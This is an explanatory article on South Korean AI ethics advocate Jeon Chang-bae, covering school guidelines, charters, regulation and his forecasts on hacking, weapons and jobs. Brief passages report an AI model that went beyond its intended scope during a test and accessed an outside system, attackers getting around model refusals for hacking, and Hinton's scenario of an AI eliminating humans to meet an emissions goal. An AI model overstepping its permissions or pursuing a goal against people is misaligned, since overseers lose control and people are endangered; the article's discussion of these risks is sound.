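# Jeon Chang-bae on AI ethics education and trustworthy AI

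## Who is Jeon Chang-bae, and how does Jeon teach AI ethics?

Jeon Chang-bae (전창배) is a South Korean advocate of AI ethics, the norms that developers, companies, governments and users should follow so that AI does not harm people. Jeon chairs the board of the International Association for AI and Ethics (IAAE, 국제인공지능윤리협회), a non-profit that drafts codes of conduct with public bodies and runs conferences for companies. Jeon's fullest recent account of this work is *한국, 미국·중국보다 AI 규제 안해…안전 고민하는 컨트롤타워 세워야*, a December 2026 interview by the reporter 박 (2026) for the news site Pressian.

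Korean institutions use the term "AI ethics" in much the same way. A 2019 study by the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a state research body, defined it as the "universal social norms" that everyone with a stake in AI should observe, plus the related technology. The definition appears in *‘인공지능(AI) 윤리 가이드라인’의 중요성과 국가별 대응 현황*, an overview of Korean guidelines. In August 2026 the government adopted national AI ethics principles based on human dignity, the common good of society and the sustainability of humankind. 정 (2026) reported in *정부, 'AI 윤리원칙' 제정…인간중심성·안전성·신뢰성 등 7대 원칙 제시* that the government wants users, public authorities and society to share the responsibility with developers.

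Jeon told 박 that the core of AI ethics is "prevention in advance", because AI can do so much damage that responding afterward is too late. As an example, Jeon cited the AI-assisted cheating scandal that prompted the interview. There had been warnings about cheating with smart glasses and similar devices in earlier exams, and education officials had met in July, but Jeon said they produced no real measures until a week before the Suneung, the national university entrance exam. Jeon compared this to mending the barn after losing the cow.

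AI literacy, the practical counterpart, is the ability to use AI, judge its output and recognise its risks. A norm such as "check what the chatbot told you" is of little use to a pupil who cannot tell a good source from a bad one. 권 (2026), in *초등생 절반이 챗GPT 쓰는데…AI 교육은 여전히 '실과 한 단원'*, cited a 2025 survey by the Korea Press Foundation in which 67.6% of teenagers had used AI in the previous week. In primary schools, AI was still a single unit of the practical arts course. Jeon sees the same lag beyond schools, and said in the Pressian interview that citizens, companies and the government are all barely aware of AI ethics. The association works with all three.

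### The association and its leaders

Jeon was already active in AI ethics by October 2020, when the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada (APF Canada) announced a cooperation agreement with the Korea Artificial Intelligence Ethics Association (KAIEA, 한국인공지능윤리협회) and listed Jeon as KAIEA's press contact. Lee Chung-ho was KAIEA's chairman at the time. According to APF Canada (2020), the partners planned joint research and conferences, and hoped to work with the United Nations and similar bodies on global AI ethics guidelines.

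KAIEA is probably the earlier name of the association that Jeon now chairs. The two Korean names differ only in their first word, "Korea" in one and "International" in the other, and Jeon is connected to both. The international name was in use by August 2022, so a change of name would fall in the 22 months between the 2020 announcement and that date. The association's ethics charter dates from 2019, so the association would have begun before the announcement. This is all inference, since the announcement was written too early to mention a later renaming.

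The association's president is Kim Myung-joo, a professor of information security at Seoul Women's University. English-language reports confuse the two offices. For example, VentureSquare's *The International Artificial Intelligence Ethics Association Holds the '2025 ASC Conference'* (2025) calls Kim chairman and, a few paragraphs later, gives Jeon the same title. Kim also holds a state post as first director of the AI Safety Research Institute. The Ministry of Science and ICT announced the appointment on 12 November 2024, and the term runs until 11 November 2027, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Professor Kim Myung-joo of Seoul Women's University Appointed as the First Director* (2024). Kim also takes part in the Global Partnership on AI, an international forum linked to the OECD.

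Jeon faults the government for acting too late, but the association is not simply an outside critic, since its president runs one of the government's own AI bodies. That position presumably helps the association be heard. It also gives readers some reason to look more closely when the association and the state praise the same policy.

### Schools

The most detailed teaching work to come out of the association is an AI literacy education guideline for schools in Jeonbuk, a province in the south-west of the country. The provincial education office announced it on 4 August 2026 and put it into effect on 1 September. As 김 (2026), in *전북교육청, 전국 최초 'AI 교육' 가이드라인 제정*, reported, the office worked with the association and set up a drafting committee of three internal and six external members. The committee studied material from other education offices, and serving teachers reviewed the draft. The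 office calls the guideline the first of its kind in the country, but this claim is best read narrowly because other offices already had material to study. The committee wrote the guideline and the education office issued it, so it is not Jeon's personal work.

The text has seven chapters and twenty articles. Its five principles are

- human agency
- critical checking of what AI produces
- responsible and ethical use
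- protection of students' rights and emotional safety
- a local style of AI education that joins the humanities, ecology and industry.

Separate articles then set out what students, parents, teachers, schools and the education office should each do.

The ethical rules apply together when a student uses a chatbot for a homework essay. The student should first check the answer against official sources, because language models invent facts ("hallucination") and reproduce biases. The student should then state in the essay which service they used, for what purpose and to what extent. If the work includes pictures or sound, the student must not synthesise another person's face or voice without permission.

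The checking rule works best for factual questions. A student can look up the date of a treaty, but no official source will settle whether a chatbot has interpreted a poem well, so the student has to judge that. The disclosure rule relies on honesty, and students will soon learn to stop admitting that they used AI if teachers mark them down for it.

Teachers have duties too. They may plan lessons with AI, but they must do the final check and make the final decision themselves. They should not use AI at all to write the descriptive parts of a student's school record, probably because these passages are supposed to convey what the teacher has seen of that student, and a chatbot hasn't observed the student.

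Another chapter deals with access. It introduces the idea of "public AI", whose benefits the whole school community should share, and provides for a network to support poorer students, students from migrant families, those in special education and young people outside school.

The guideline is not legally binding, and the office describes it as a voluntary norm. It neither bans nor requires any particular AI service, and each school can adapt the text to its circumstances. This approach is milder than some of the foreign examples Jeon cites. In the Pressian interview, Jeon said that New York state and Norway keep AI out of lessons in primary and middle schools. Jeon offered these as evidence that other places regulate more than South Korea, but did not propose a classroom ban there. Still, the association has put its name to a guideline meant to help children become good at using AI in class.

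In early November, the education office sent every school in the province a handbook explaining the guideline and how to apply it, 김 (2026) reported in *전북교육청, AI 리터러시 교육 가이드라인 현장 적용 돕는다*. The office has promised to review the guideline at least once a year and is preparing teaching materials for each level of school.

Then, on 23 November, the office announced a training scheme for all its teachers from 2027, as 박 (2026) reports in *전북교육청, 모든 교원 'AI 교육역량' 높인다*. The basic course opens with a unit on deciding when to use AI and when not to. Teachers then practise in person in groups of about twenty, each with a device and with help from assistant instructors, and every participant makes something they can use in class. An advanced course covers lesson and assessment design, the province's own AI teaching platform, and tools that teachers build for their own schools. The rule for assessment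 is that the teacher goes first and AI assists. The office also plans to train 110 lead teachers and 40 instructors, who will coach their colleagues.

The opening unit is close to what Jeon means by prevention, since it has teachers stop and think before they use AI. Most of the rest is about using AI well, so a teacher could finish the course much better at using AI but only slightly better at ethics. The scheme belongs to the education office, though, so the association should get neither credit nor blame for that balance.

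In October 2026 the association also adopted a "child-rights-based AI charter" with ChildFund Korea (초록우산), a children's charity, according to 박 of Pressian. Literacy teaching prepares children to deal with AI as they find it, while a rights-based approach shifts some of the burden to other people, usually the adults who build a service or let children use it. Jeon made a similar point about American states that require chatbots to keep sexual material and information about self-harm away from minors, which classroom teaching cannot do.

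### Companies

The association runs AI Safety Compass, a conference for companies. The second edition, in 2025, drew about 130 people from finance, education, law and other fields to Google's startup campus in Seoul. Its theme was corporate competitiveness, and VentureSquare listed seven main talks. The conference took place a few months before the AI Basic Act, South Korea's general law on AI, took effect in January 2026.

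Two of the talks had little to do with ethics. Gong Jin-ho of the Ministry of Science and ICT explained how the government hopes to make South Korea one of the world's top three in AI through computing infrastructure, training and research funding. Lee Kyung-ha of the Korea Institute of Science and Technology Information described AI that automates the whole process of scientific research. Kim Myung-joo, speaking as director of the AI Safety Research Institute, argued that leading companies abroad set up risk management before they commercialise a technology, and that safety could be the key to lasting national competitiveness.

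The company speakers were more practical. Han Young-seop of the telecoms operator LG U+ presented technology to block voice phishing, a form of telephone fraud. Hwang Min-young of Select Star talked about keeping generative AI accurate and stable when a firm introduces it, and Pyo Cheol-min of AI3 discussed protecting personal data in a corporate chatbot. Joo Hyung-min of Wanted Lab spoke on how a company builds the skills to adopt AI. By a rough count, four of the seven talks dealt with harm or reliability and three with growth and adoption.

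In short remarks, Jeon said it was time for businesses and society to "set the direction of ethics and legal systems ...". Jeon also hoped the event would bring industry's views into the detailed policies that were to follow the Act. This makes the conference a channel for lobbying as well as a place of instruction, and the two purposes can conflict, since a firm may attend to learn how to avoid harm or to argue for lighter rules. The theme of competitiveness gives managers a reason to listen, but the argument is weakest where it matters most, in cases where the safe choice costs money and wins no customers.

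An earlier event, Gen AI Innovation 2024, focused more on skills. The association and a group called AI Korea Community held it in Seoul in October 2024. The Asia Business Daily (2024) described it as a mix of expert lectures and hands-on training, with a chance to meet representatives of companies such as Freepik, which suggests it was mainly for learning to use generative AI.

### Officials and citizens

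The association has worked with Seoul since at least 16 August 2022, when it signed an agreement with the Seoul Digital Foundation. Lim reported in *Seoul Digital Foundation, Joint Collaboration with the International Association for Artificial Intelligence* that the agreement covered joint research on the ethics of AI and the metaverse (shared virtual worlds), training for specialists, joint classes for residents, and public events such as conferences and hearings. Jeon sounded much less worried at the signing than in the 2026 interview, saying that data from the city and its residents, combined with AI and the metaverse, could solve urban problems and benefit citizens. Kang Yo-sik, the foundation's chairman, was only slightly more cautious, saying that digital ethics must spread along with the technology.

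In December 2025 the association signed a memorandum of understanding with the city government, which 박 counts as part of the association's work on ethical guidance for AI. Discussion in Seoul has since moved on to how a city should put such guidance into practice, the subject of a forum held by the Seoul AI Foundation and the newspaper Electronic Times on 7 October 2026. 정 (2026), in *AI 도입보다 중요한 건 신뢰”…서울형 AI 윤리 해법 찾는다*, reported calls there for the city to examine risks before it adopts a system, watch for problems while it runs and change the rules in response. The first step applies Jeon's idea of prevention as an office procedure, which requires more of officials than attending a class.

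### Evidence on results

An audience of 130 and a handbook in every school show how widely this teaching reaches, but not whether it works. The Jeonbuk guideline had been in force for exactly three months when Pressian interviewed Jeon, too short a time to expect much change in how students behave.

Better evidence may come from the province's training scheme. According to 박 of the news site iNews24, the education office will measure teachers' competence before and after every course, instead of just counting who completed it. The first results cannot arrive before the main regional courses start in March 2027. Teachers are likely to get better at using AI during 2027 even without a course, so a simple before-and-after comparison could overstate the course's effect. A comparison with teachers still waiting to take the course would be fairer. The reliability of the results will also depend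 on whether teachers take a test or rate themselves.

Even a good result would only concern teachers' competence. It would not show that students had learned the rules or followed them. As the cheating scandal shows, a student may know that AI help has to be declared and still wear smart glasses into an exam. Jeon does not expect teaching and voluntary codes to solve this problem. Jeon told Pressian that guidelines cannot prevent every harm and that legal measures are necessary where they fail.

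## What does Jeon mean by trustworthy AI, and which rules should secure it?

Trustworthy AI is AI that people have good reason to rely on because it is safe, fair, transparent and accountable. Human-centred AI serves human dignity and welfare, and leaves final decisions to people. Jeon approaches both ideas practically, and in the Pressian interview talks mostly about who could get hurt and what someone should have done beforehand.

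Jeon wants companies to think about a product's risks while they are still making it, and users to know what can go wrong. Jeon also wants bystanders to be able to tell when someone nearby has switched on smart glasses. This last demand widens the usual idea of trust, which concerns the person who uses a system, to include people who never chose to rely on it, such as someone whom a stranger films in a bathhouse.

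### The 2019 charter

The Charter of Artificial Intelligence Ethics, published in October 2019 by KAIEA (probably the association's earlier name), contains a fuller list of requirements. Because the charter is the organisation's text, it is better evidence of the tradition Jeon works in than of Jeon's personal views.

KAIEA's charter has five chapters and 37 articles, and its purpose is to recognise the adverse effects and risks of AI and find ways to respond. *The Threat of AI and Our Response* (Hwang and Park, 2020) compares it with six other Korean charters, sorting the contents of all seven into fourteen topics. By a count of the results, KAIEA's charter covers thirteen topics, more than any of the others.

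The first chapter starts with human benefit and happiness (Article 1) and human dignity (Article 2), and Articles 4, 6 and 7 keep people in control of AI. The second chapter is more technical, covering explainable algorithms (Article 11), malfunctions (12 and 16), discrimination and the use of data (13 and 14), and monitoring after a product is on the market (19). The third chapter covers responsibility when something goes wrong, and Article 29 concerns people's ability to check whether a product uses AI. Chapters two to four each limit the purposes of AI (Articles 8, 22 and 33). The final articles, 36 and 37, are about sharing the benefits with the whole of society.

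The charter also calls for a kill switch, a means of shutting an AI system down. Hwang and Park explain that the switch is needed because AI can learn on its own, and not necessarily toward the goal its makers intended.

The only topic they did not find in KAIEA's charter is improving people's ability to use AI. This gap is surprising because KAIEA's most detailed work today, the Jeonbuk guideline, is about AI literacy.

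### Seven charters and seven threats

Hwang and Park then asked whether the charters were any use against the dangers people expected from AI. From news articles and research they drew up seven threats:

- discrimination by AI
- AI that ranks the value of human lives
- lethal AI weapons
- AI-based cyberattacks
- excessive intrusion on privacy
- loss of jobs to AI
- exclusion of people who struggle with digital technology.

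For each threat, Hwang and Park marked under each of the fourteen topics where the charters responded appropriately and where they lacked a needed response. The charters dealt worst with job loss, for which Hwang and Park found no adequate response under any topic. They thought the charters should at least have addressed it under human dignity, since people who lose their work still have a right to live, and under human benefit, since one person's gain should not bring misfortune to another.

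Hwang and Park accept that people disagree about whether unemployment belongs in an ethics charter, since it could be seen as an economic problem. But they point out that an international survey of 84 AI ethics documents found concern about the job market under both fairness and sustainability.

Hwang and Park's finding on weapons raises more doubt about voluntary codes. The charters did fairly well on paper, but South Korea had been developing an armed robot for its border with the North since 2006 and unveiled it in 2007, the same year the commerce ministry drafted a charter of robot ethics. Hwang and Park suggested that this was possible because the charters are not compulsory, and they expected military competition to make the weapons provisions hard to carry out. They also complained that the charters explain how to respond to threats but seldom why. In their view, a charter designed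 to protect constitutional rights could have legal force.

The marks are Hwang and Park's own judgements and cover only the charters' wording. Because the two researchers marked the seven charters as a group, their results also don't show whether KAIEA's charter did better on jobs than the others.

### The government's principles of August 2026

The government's current list is in *대한민국 인공지능 윤리원칙* (2026), a joint text by the ministries concerned (관계부처 합동). It sets out three values (human dignity, the common good and sustainability) and seven principles: human-centredness, privacy protection, fairness and inclusiveness, accountability, safety, reliability and transparency. The ministries issued it under Article 27 of the AI Basic Act, but it is voluntary and does not replace any law. They declined to rank the principles. If two conflict, the people involved have to balance them case by case.

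The text succeeds government standards from 2020, which were also voluntary. Those standards rested on human dignity, the common good and the fitness of technology for its purpose, according to the law firm Shin & Kim's *과학기술정보통신부 국가 인공지능 윤리기준 발표* (2020). Sustainability has since replaced the third principle. An article on the developers' forum PyTorchKR, *대한민국 정부가 공개한 '인공지능 윤리원칙'* (2026), links the revision to the growing abilities of AI. It cites a footnote in the government's background material about a model that went beyond its intended scope during a performance test and accessed an outside system.

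This probably explains why the new text differs from the 2019 charter on human control. The ministries accept that people can no longer supervise every step an AI system takes. They ask developers to define what the system may do and, where necessary, to provide a way to check, limit or stop it. This is weaker than putting human decisions first everywhere, but more realistic for software that carries out long tasks by itself.

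The ministries also split "trustworthy" into parts. Reliability means that a system meets a minimum standard of performance, stays within its permissions and undergoes regular checks. Safety means that it does not harm people's lives, health or property, or society at large. A system can be reliable without being safe. For example, the better smart glasses are at answering exam questions, the more useful they are for cheating. Most of Jeon's worries are about safety in this sense.

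The government has gone further on AI literacy than KAIEA did in 2019, since the ministries make AI literacy education a task of the state. It has made less progress on jobs. The preamble mentions changes in employment as a current problem, but none of the seven principles addresses them, so the gap that Hwang and Park found largely remains.

Cho (2026) reported in *Gangnam Perspective* that industry was highly wary of the principles because they could become the basis for self-assessment checklists and influence later changes to the law. The first worry is justified, since the ministries do plan such a checklist. However, they add that their explanatory notes should not be read as creating new duties, and Cho thought the standards softer than they may seem.

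### Jeon's argument for prevention

Jeon argues for rules partly because awareness of AI ethics has not kept up with the technology. AI is still at an early stage, Jeon told 박 of Pressian, but it is developing very fast, and some people use it far more than others. Jeon also thinks that AI affects people much more than other technologies do, for good and ill, and therefore emphasizes prevention.

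Prevention takes foresight, and if people are slow to notice what AI can do, they will also be slow to see which harms to prevent. Jeon proposes starting with discussion among citizens, companies and governments, since none of them can solve the problem alone. The discussion should lead to guidelines, which Jeon prefers to laws as a starting point because no legislature can regulate everything and because guidelines are useful even without penalties. They make people talk through the risks in advance, help companies improve their products and warn users.

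Law is needed where guidelines cannot prevent the harm. Starting with guidelines is sensible for ordinary products, because most companies want to avoid accidents. It works less well against people who intend to break the rules, as the exam affair shows.

### The exam affair

Smart glasses were among the devices at issue in the cheating scandal around the 2026 Suneung. Glasses with a camera can send a question to an AI model and relay the answer to the wearer, who needs no visible phone or notes.

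Jeon blames the education authorities for acting only a week before the exam, despite the earlier warnings and their meeting in July. Jeon told 박 that this was too late to save public trust in the exam's fairness. Jeon concluded that the authorities had neither recognised nor predicted the disruption AI could cause.

The affair is good evidence for Jeon's complaint about delay, but it is an easy case for prevention because the danger was specific, the exam date was fixed, and the authorities had roughly four months from July to prepare. It does not show that they could have prevented a harm nobody had warned them about. The charter's monitoring and kill switch would help more against such a harm than an early meeting would.

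Jeon gave two examples of laws that could address harms guidelines cannot prevent, such as deliberate cheating. One would bar anyone who uses AI to cheat in the Suneung from retaking it for ten years. The other would require smart glasses to give off a light or sound when they are on, so that others notice.

Jeon's ten-year ban is severe. An eighteen-year-old caught cheating could not try again until the age of twenty-eight, whereas Korean law has long cancelled cheaters' results and, in serious cases, barred them from the next year's exam. Because the ban is imposed after the event, it can prevent cheating only through deterrence. It may deter some candidates, but only if they expect to be caught, and smart glasses are attractive because they are hard to spot.

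The signal fits Jeon's own principle better. It would help invigilators during exams, as well as people in changing rooms and bathhouses. But a cheat can tape over a light or disable a speaker, and glasses from abroad may have neither. Even with honest users, if the light is on whenever the glasses are on, bystanders will see it all day and cannot tell whether the camera is recording. In an exam hall, a search at the door would probably do more to stop cheating.

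### A national ethics committee

Jeon wants the government to set up a National AI Ethics Committee (국가AI윤리위원회) under the prime minister's office, as a "control tower" for AI ethics. The exam affair shows why this could help. Education officials deal with smart glasses on exam day, but rules for the devices themselves belong with the parts of government that handle electronics and privacy. A body above the ministries could notice such a problem early and assign someone to solve it.

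The July meeting is a reason for caution, though, because by Jeon's account it led to nothing practical. A committee that can only advise might have the same result. Whether it helped would depend on its powers, such as the power to set a ministry a deadline.

### Does South Korea regulate less than the United States and China?

Jeon told 박 that South Korea regulates AI less than the two leading AI powers, and even that Korean regulation is close to non-existent. "Close to non-existent" is too strong, since the AI Basic Act is now in force. As passed in December 2024, the Act requires companies to tell users in advance when a product relies on generative AI, and to label the output. It adds further duties for the largest models and for "high-impact" uses such as medical care, hiring and loans.

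Jeon's criticism of the penalties is much better founded. Jeon called them a slap on the wrist compared with those in the European Union and elsewhere. The Act caps its fines at 30 million won, around 20,000 US dollars, which is trivial for a large company. The top fine under the EU's AI Act is 35 million euros or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Korean science ministry also announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose any fines.

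Jeon praised China as the first country to require a mark on AI content made with deepfake technology, while acknowledging that some Chinese rules exist to stop criticism of the government. China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require both visible labels and hidden ones in the file's data. The Korean Act also contains a labelling duty, which weakens the comparison. The two countries differ more in how hard they press companies to comply than in whether a rule exists.

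For the United States, Jeon relied on state rules that shield children from harmful chatbot content, and said that states also stop chatbots from keeping children online too long. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, is close to this description. It requires safeguards against self-harm and against sexual content for minors, but it doesn't limit how long minors can use a chatbot. The chatbot only has to remind them to take a break every three hours. Even if the classroom bans in New York state and Norway are as strict as Jeon described, they restrict schools, so they are weak evidence of how heavily a country regulates its AI companies.

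So the claim holds for some harms, especially to children, and for the size of penalties, but it is doubtful for regulation in general. South Korea has one general law for the whole country, while a chatbot company in the United States may face strict duties in one state and hardly any in another.

### The cost to competitiveness

Jeon proposes voluntary guidelines for prevention, and laws for things that amount to crimes. When 박 raised the common worry that stronger ethics and regulation would make South Korea less competitive in a fierce race, Jeon replied that people who say this mistake all of AI ethics and safety for regulation that holds the industry back. Jeon said that a company that would not accept a rule against secret filming in bathhouses is just a bad company, and that it would be absurd to leave killer robots or deepfake sex crimes unpunished.

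This argument is convincing for the cases Jeon has picked, but almost nobody disputes those cases. The worry about competitiveness is mostly about lawful products with compliance burdens, such as a hiring tool that requires paperwork or a medical product delayed while a small firm tests it. A rule against deepfake crimes doesn't affect these products.

Jeon's other reply was that the leaders regulate too. The United States and China have rules and are still ahead, and frontier companies such as OpenAI take their own safety measures, for instance to stop their models from explaining how to make weapons. These examples show that some safety work is compatible with leading the field, but rules could still hold other countries back, because the United States and China have advantages in money, computing power and market size that could easily outweigh the burden of regulation. An opponent of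 regulation could also argue that if companies already protect people voluntarily, the law need not force them.

Jeon goes beyond defence and argues that South Korea could gain a strength of its own by developing AI technology and ethics together. Participants in an October 2026 panel, which 정 covered for Electronic Times, similarly argued that "moral leadership" in safety and trust could set Korean AI apart in world markets. This would be true if foreign customers were willing to pay more for safer products or if their governments required them. The EU's fines give companies that sell there some reason to care about safety. In markets without such rules, a safer Korean product still has to compete on price and quality, and Jeon's argument would need evidence that buyers there value the added safety.

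## Which dangers does Jeon foresee, and is a threat to humanity's survival among them?

When 박 asked for more detail about the harm AI does, Jeon described hacking, AI weapons and the loss of jobs. Jeon expects all of these to get much worse, but does not say in any of these answers that AI could end humanity.

### Hacking

Jeon said that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, now let anyone become a hacker. Breaking into a network used to take someone who could find a weak point, write code to exploit it and move between machines without getting caught. An agent can do much of this for a person who only names the target.

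This is roughly right about skill, but "anyone" goes a little too far. The companies that run the leading models try to block such requests, so an attacker has to get around the block or download a model that lacks one. Defenders can also use agents to find security holes first, though a small water utility may need months to fix a hole that an agent finds in an hour.

As recent examples, Jeon said hackers had stolen personal data from one of South Korea's five big financial companies and had spoiled food in France by raising the temperature of internet-connected refrigerators across the country. Jeon did not name the company, the maker of the refrigerators or the date of either attack, so Jeon's account alone does not establish that either happened. The breach is easy to believe, since Lotte Card, a large Korean card company, admitted in 2025 that hackers had taken data on almost three million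 customers. The French story needs better support, because one attack could probably reach refrigerators all over a country only if they shared a manufacturer or a control service.

Even if both stories are accurate, they are weak evidence about agents, because Jeon did not say outright that the hackers in either case used AI.

Jeon's larger worry is that, if AI hacking improves, attackers could go beyond stealing data to transferring money out of accounts and paralysing financial services. An attack on public infrastructure would directly threaten citizens' survival, including their access to food, clothing and shelter, and the damage could run to hundreds of trillions of won.

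Jeon did not explain the figure of 300 trillion won (about 200 billion US dollars). South Korea produces roughly 2,600 trillion won of goods and services a year, or 7 trillion a day, so lost output alone would reach 300 trillion only if the whole economy stopped for about six weeks. A long failure of the national power grid might come close, because payments, water pumps and cold storage all need electricity. A loss that large is therefore possible, but it would be a national disaster, and most attacks on infrastructure, such as one on a single bank or city, would cost far less.

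### Autonomous weapons

Jeon said the wars between the United States and Iran, Israel and the Palestinians, and Russia and Ukraine have all become drone wars. People used to steer the drones, Jeon said, but now the drones use AI to kill people on the spot. Jeon added that armoured vehicles, aircraft and ships are getting AI too, and that a start-up is building humanoid killer robots like those in films.

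The claim that AI weapons are already in use is well supported. In November 2024, Asia Business Daily's *'AI Killer Robots' Controlling Ukraine and Gaza Strip... Is This Okay?* described them in combat in Ukraine and Gaza. It is much less clear that AI has replaced the human operator. The Arms Control Association's *Will AI Weapons of War Start Communicating with Each Other?* also treats the drones in Ukraine and Gaza as early killer robots, but says they remain largely under human control.

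Part of the disagreement is about what counts as AI killing someone. An operator may pick a target on a screen and let AI fly the drone the last stretch, so that it can still hit if jamming cuts the radio link. An autonomous weapon in the strict sense also selects its own target. Jeon's description fits both, although the moral difference between them is large. The practical difference may be shrinking, because jamming gives armies a reason to leave more to the machine.

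After discussing armies, Jeon said that criminal groups are likely to routinely carry out terrorist attacks with AI robots in the middle of Gwanghwamun, the ceremonial centre of Seoul, unless the whole world recognises the problem and regulates it.

Such an attack is possible, and would more likely involve cheap drones than humanoids, which are expensive and conspicuous. AI would help the attackers because nobody would have to stand nearby with a controller, and one person could launch many drones at once. But attacks would not easily become routine, because the group would still need explosives and people willing to kill, and the police would respond to the first attack by making the next one harder. Jeon gave no date for the forecast, so it is hard to test.

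Governments have started work on the international rules that Jeon wants. On 21 November 2026, ten days before the interview, a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to begin developing rules for autonomous weapons, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The agreement took 13 years of discussion. Experts now have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

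Jeon complained that there were still no countermeasures in war or the other main fields that AI affects. The Geneva decision only slightly weakens this complaint, because it is an agreement to draft rules and does not yet restrain any weapon.

Even a binding treaty would do little to protect Gwanghwamun, because it would bind states, and a gang could buy ordinary drones in a shop and add the explosives and software itself. A treaty might still help indirectly by leaving fewer military weapons for criminals to buy or steal. But controls on explosives and on drone flights over crowds would probably help more, and South Korea can tighten those on its own.

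### Jobs

Jeon's most far-reaching forecast is about work. Jeon said that AI now mainly replaces software developers and professionals, but that eventually everyone, including manual workers, will lose their jobs whether they like it or not. Jeon does not expect this forecast to prove wrong, because AI is developing so fast.

Employment studies partly support Jeon's account of the present. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but total headcount has not discernibly fallen, according to the Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026).

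These numbers are worrying for programming students, but they fall far short of what Jeon predicts. Firms can create a gap like the Stanford one without dismissing anyone, by hiring fewer beginners. Both studies cover jobs where AI is already strong, so they provide little evidence about work such as plumbing.

They do not refute Jeon either, since they cover only the first few years of a change that Jeon expects to take longer. The case for Jeon's view is that if machines can eventually do every job better and more cheaply than people, employers will have no commercial reason to hire anyone. Recent progress has made it easier to believe that machines will become that capable and cheap.

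But Jeon uses speed as a reason to expect change everywhere, when it is mainly a reason to expect it soon. Automating manual work requires robots as well as software, and building, selling and maintaining robots takes longer than copying a program. Some jobs, such as priest or footballer, exist because people want a human to do them, and others may survive because the law requires a human. If people are to keep the final say over AI, as human-centred AI demands, somebody has to be employed to make those decisions. A society that followed the principles Jeon promotes would therefore keep at least some judges, doctors and teachers, even if machines did the work better.

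Jeon said that governments and companies must solve the problem, because people who lose their jobs lose their livelihood, but he did not propose a specific measure in that answer. The right measure depends a lot on which forecast is correct. If AI mostly shuts young people out of office work, a government can subsidise training posts and help them move into other fields. If everyone loses their job, retraining is pointless. Unemployment insurance would also fail, because wage contributions fund it, and the state would have to support people by taxing whoever owned the machines. Jeon's wish to act in advance is reasonable in both cases, but a government can't prepare properly for the second without deciding who will pay.

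### Existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. Torres (2017), in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, similarly defined it as a risk of extinction or the irreversible decline of civilization. Because the decline must be irreversible, a disaster that kills millions of people is not existential if the survivors can recover.

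By this standard, the dangers Jeon describes are mostly not existential. A country can rebuild its power grid, and terrorism in Seoul, however horrible, would not threaten the species. Hacking comes closer, by some experts' accounts. *인류가 'AI' 때문에 멸종한다면... 구체적인 멸종 이유 3가지* (채, 2026) relays a BBC article in which experts named three possible routes to extinction: attacks on infrastructure, biological weapons, and an AI that kills people as a side effect of pursuing the wrong goal. To threaten the species, a hacking attack would have to hit most of the world at once and last until nobody could restore food and water. Jeon did speak of citizens' "survival" but then estimated the damage in won, which suggests that the country would be badly damaged but survive.

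Universal job loss could also become an existential threat if people no longer needed for any work permanently lost their influence over those who controlled the machines. Jeon spoke of unemployment as a threat to people's livelihoods and did not make this argument.

Most warnings about extinction involve a different danger, superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. 이 (2026), in the column *AI가 답했다 "인간을 없애라"*, retold an argument by Geoffrey Hinton, who won the Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks. In his scenario, people ask an AI to reduce carbon dioxide. The AI breaks this goal into smaller ones, works out that humans are the main source of emissions and concludes that getting rid of them is the most complete solution. An AI could do this without hating anyone if its goal left out something people care about and it had enough power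 to act on that goal.

An AI clever enough to carry out this plan could know that nobody wanted it and still go ahead, because knowing what people want is different from aiming at it. A salesman who signs up fake customers to meet a target knows that the boss wanted real ones. So the argument depends on whether developers can make an AI pursue the intended goal as reliably as they can make it understand the goal.

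Another part of the worry is that there may be little time to find out. In September 2026, 22 AI researchers, including Hinton, published a paper on an "intelligence explosion" through a Cambridge University programme on AI science and policy. In such an explosion, AI that can do AI research builds better AI, which does the research faster still, and people may lose control along the way. The researchers warn that, in the extreme case, humanity could end up marginalised or extinct. 김 (2026), in *AI 지능 폭발 통제 못하면 인류 멸망” vs “AI는 폭주 안한다*, contrasted this warning with the view of Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who flatly denied that AI would run out of control. Huang sells the chips that AI developers need, which is a reason to be cautious about his denial but doesn't prove it wrong.

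Hinton told an informal briefing for the US Congress in mid-September that the country had perhaps a year to put rules and safeguards in place. 이 divided the remedies such experts propose into stricter responsibility for developers, including a kill switch, and international cooperation. Cooperation is difficult because each country fears falling behind a rival if it slows down. The United States and China did agree at a summit on 24 September to set up an emergency hotline for AI.

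Jeon also wants the joint discussion of AI to be global. But people who fear different things can agree on a remedy. A way to shut down an AI system is useful against a faulty delivery robot as well as a superintelligence, and countries can cooperate against ordinary hackers.

### Jeon on superintelligence

Jeon mentioned superintelligence in the Pressian interview while arguing that the United States regulates AI more than South Korea does. Jeon said some American lawmakers had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence.

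The bill Jeon meant remains unidentified. Jeon did not name it or its sponsors, and the Korean word Jeon used for lawmakers (의원) could mean members of Congress or of a state legislature. Two well-known proposals are similar but do not match. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support, but it did so in an open letter, not a bill. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in September 2025, but it would require developers to submit advanced AI to federal testing, not ban it. In any case, a bill that lawmakers have only introduced is weak evidence of how strictly a country regulates.

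The bill is also weak evidence of what Jeon fears, because Jeon used it as an example of foreign regulation and did not endorse it or explain the reasons for it. Someone might want to ban superintelligence to prevent extinction, to protect jobs, or to stop one company from becoming too powerful.

It is unclear whether Jeon thinks AI could end humanity. No known column, lecture or interview by Jeon from before the 2026 interview discusses human extinction, superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, so there is no earlier view to compare with that interview. Some may exist, because Korean columns and lectures are hard to trace by a speaker's name. The association's charter and the opinions of its president, Kim Myung-joo, are not evidence of Jeon's view, since Jeon may disagree with either.
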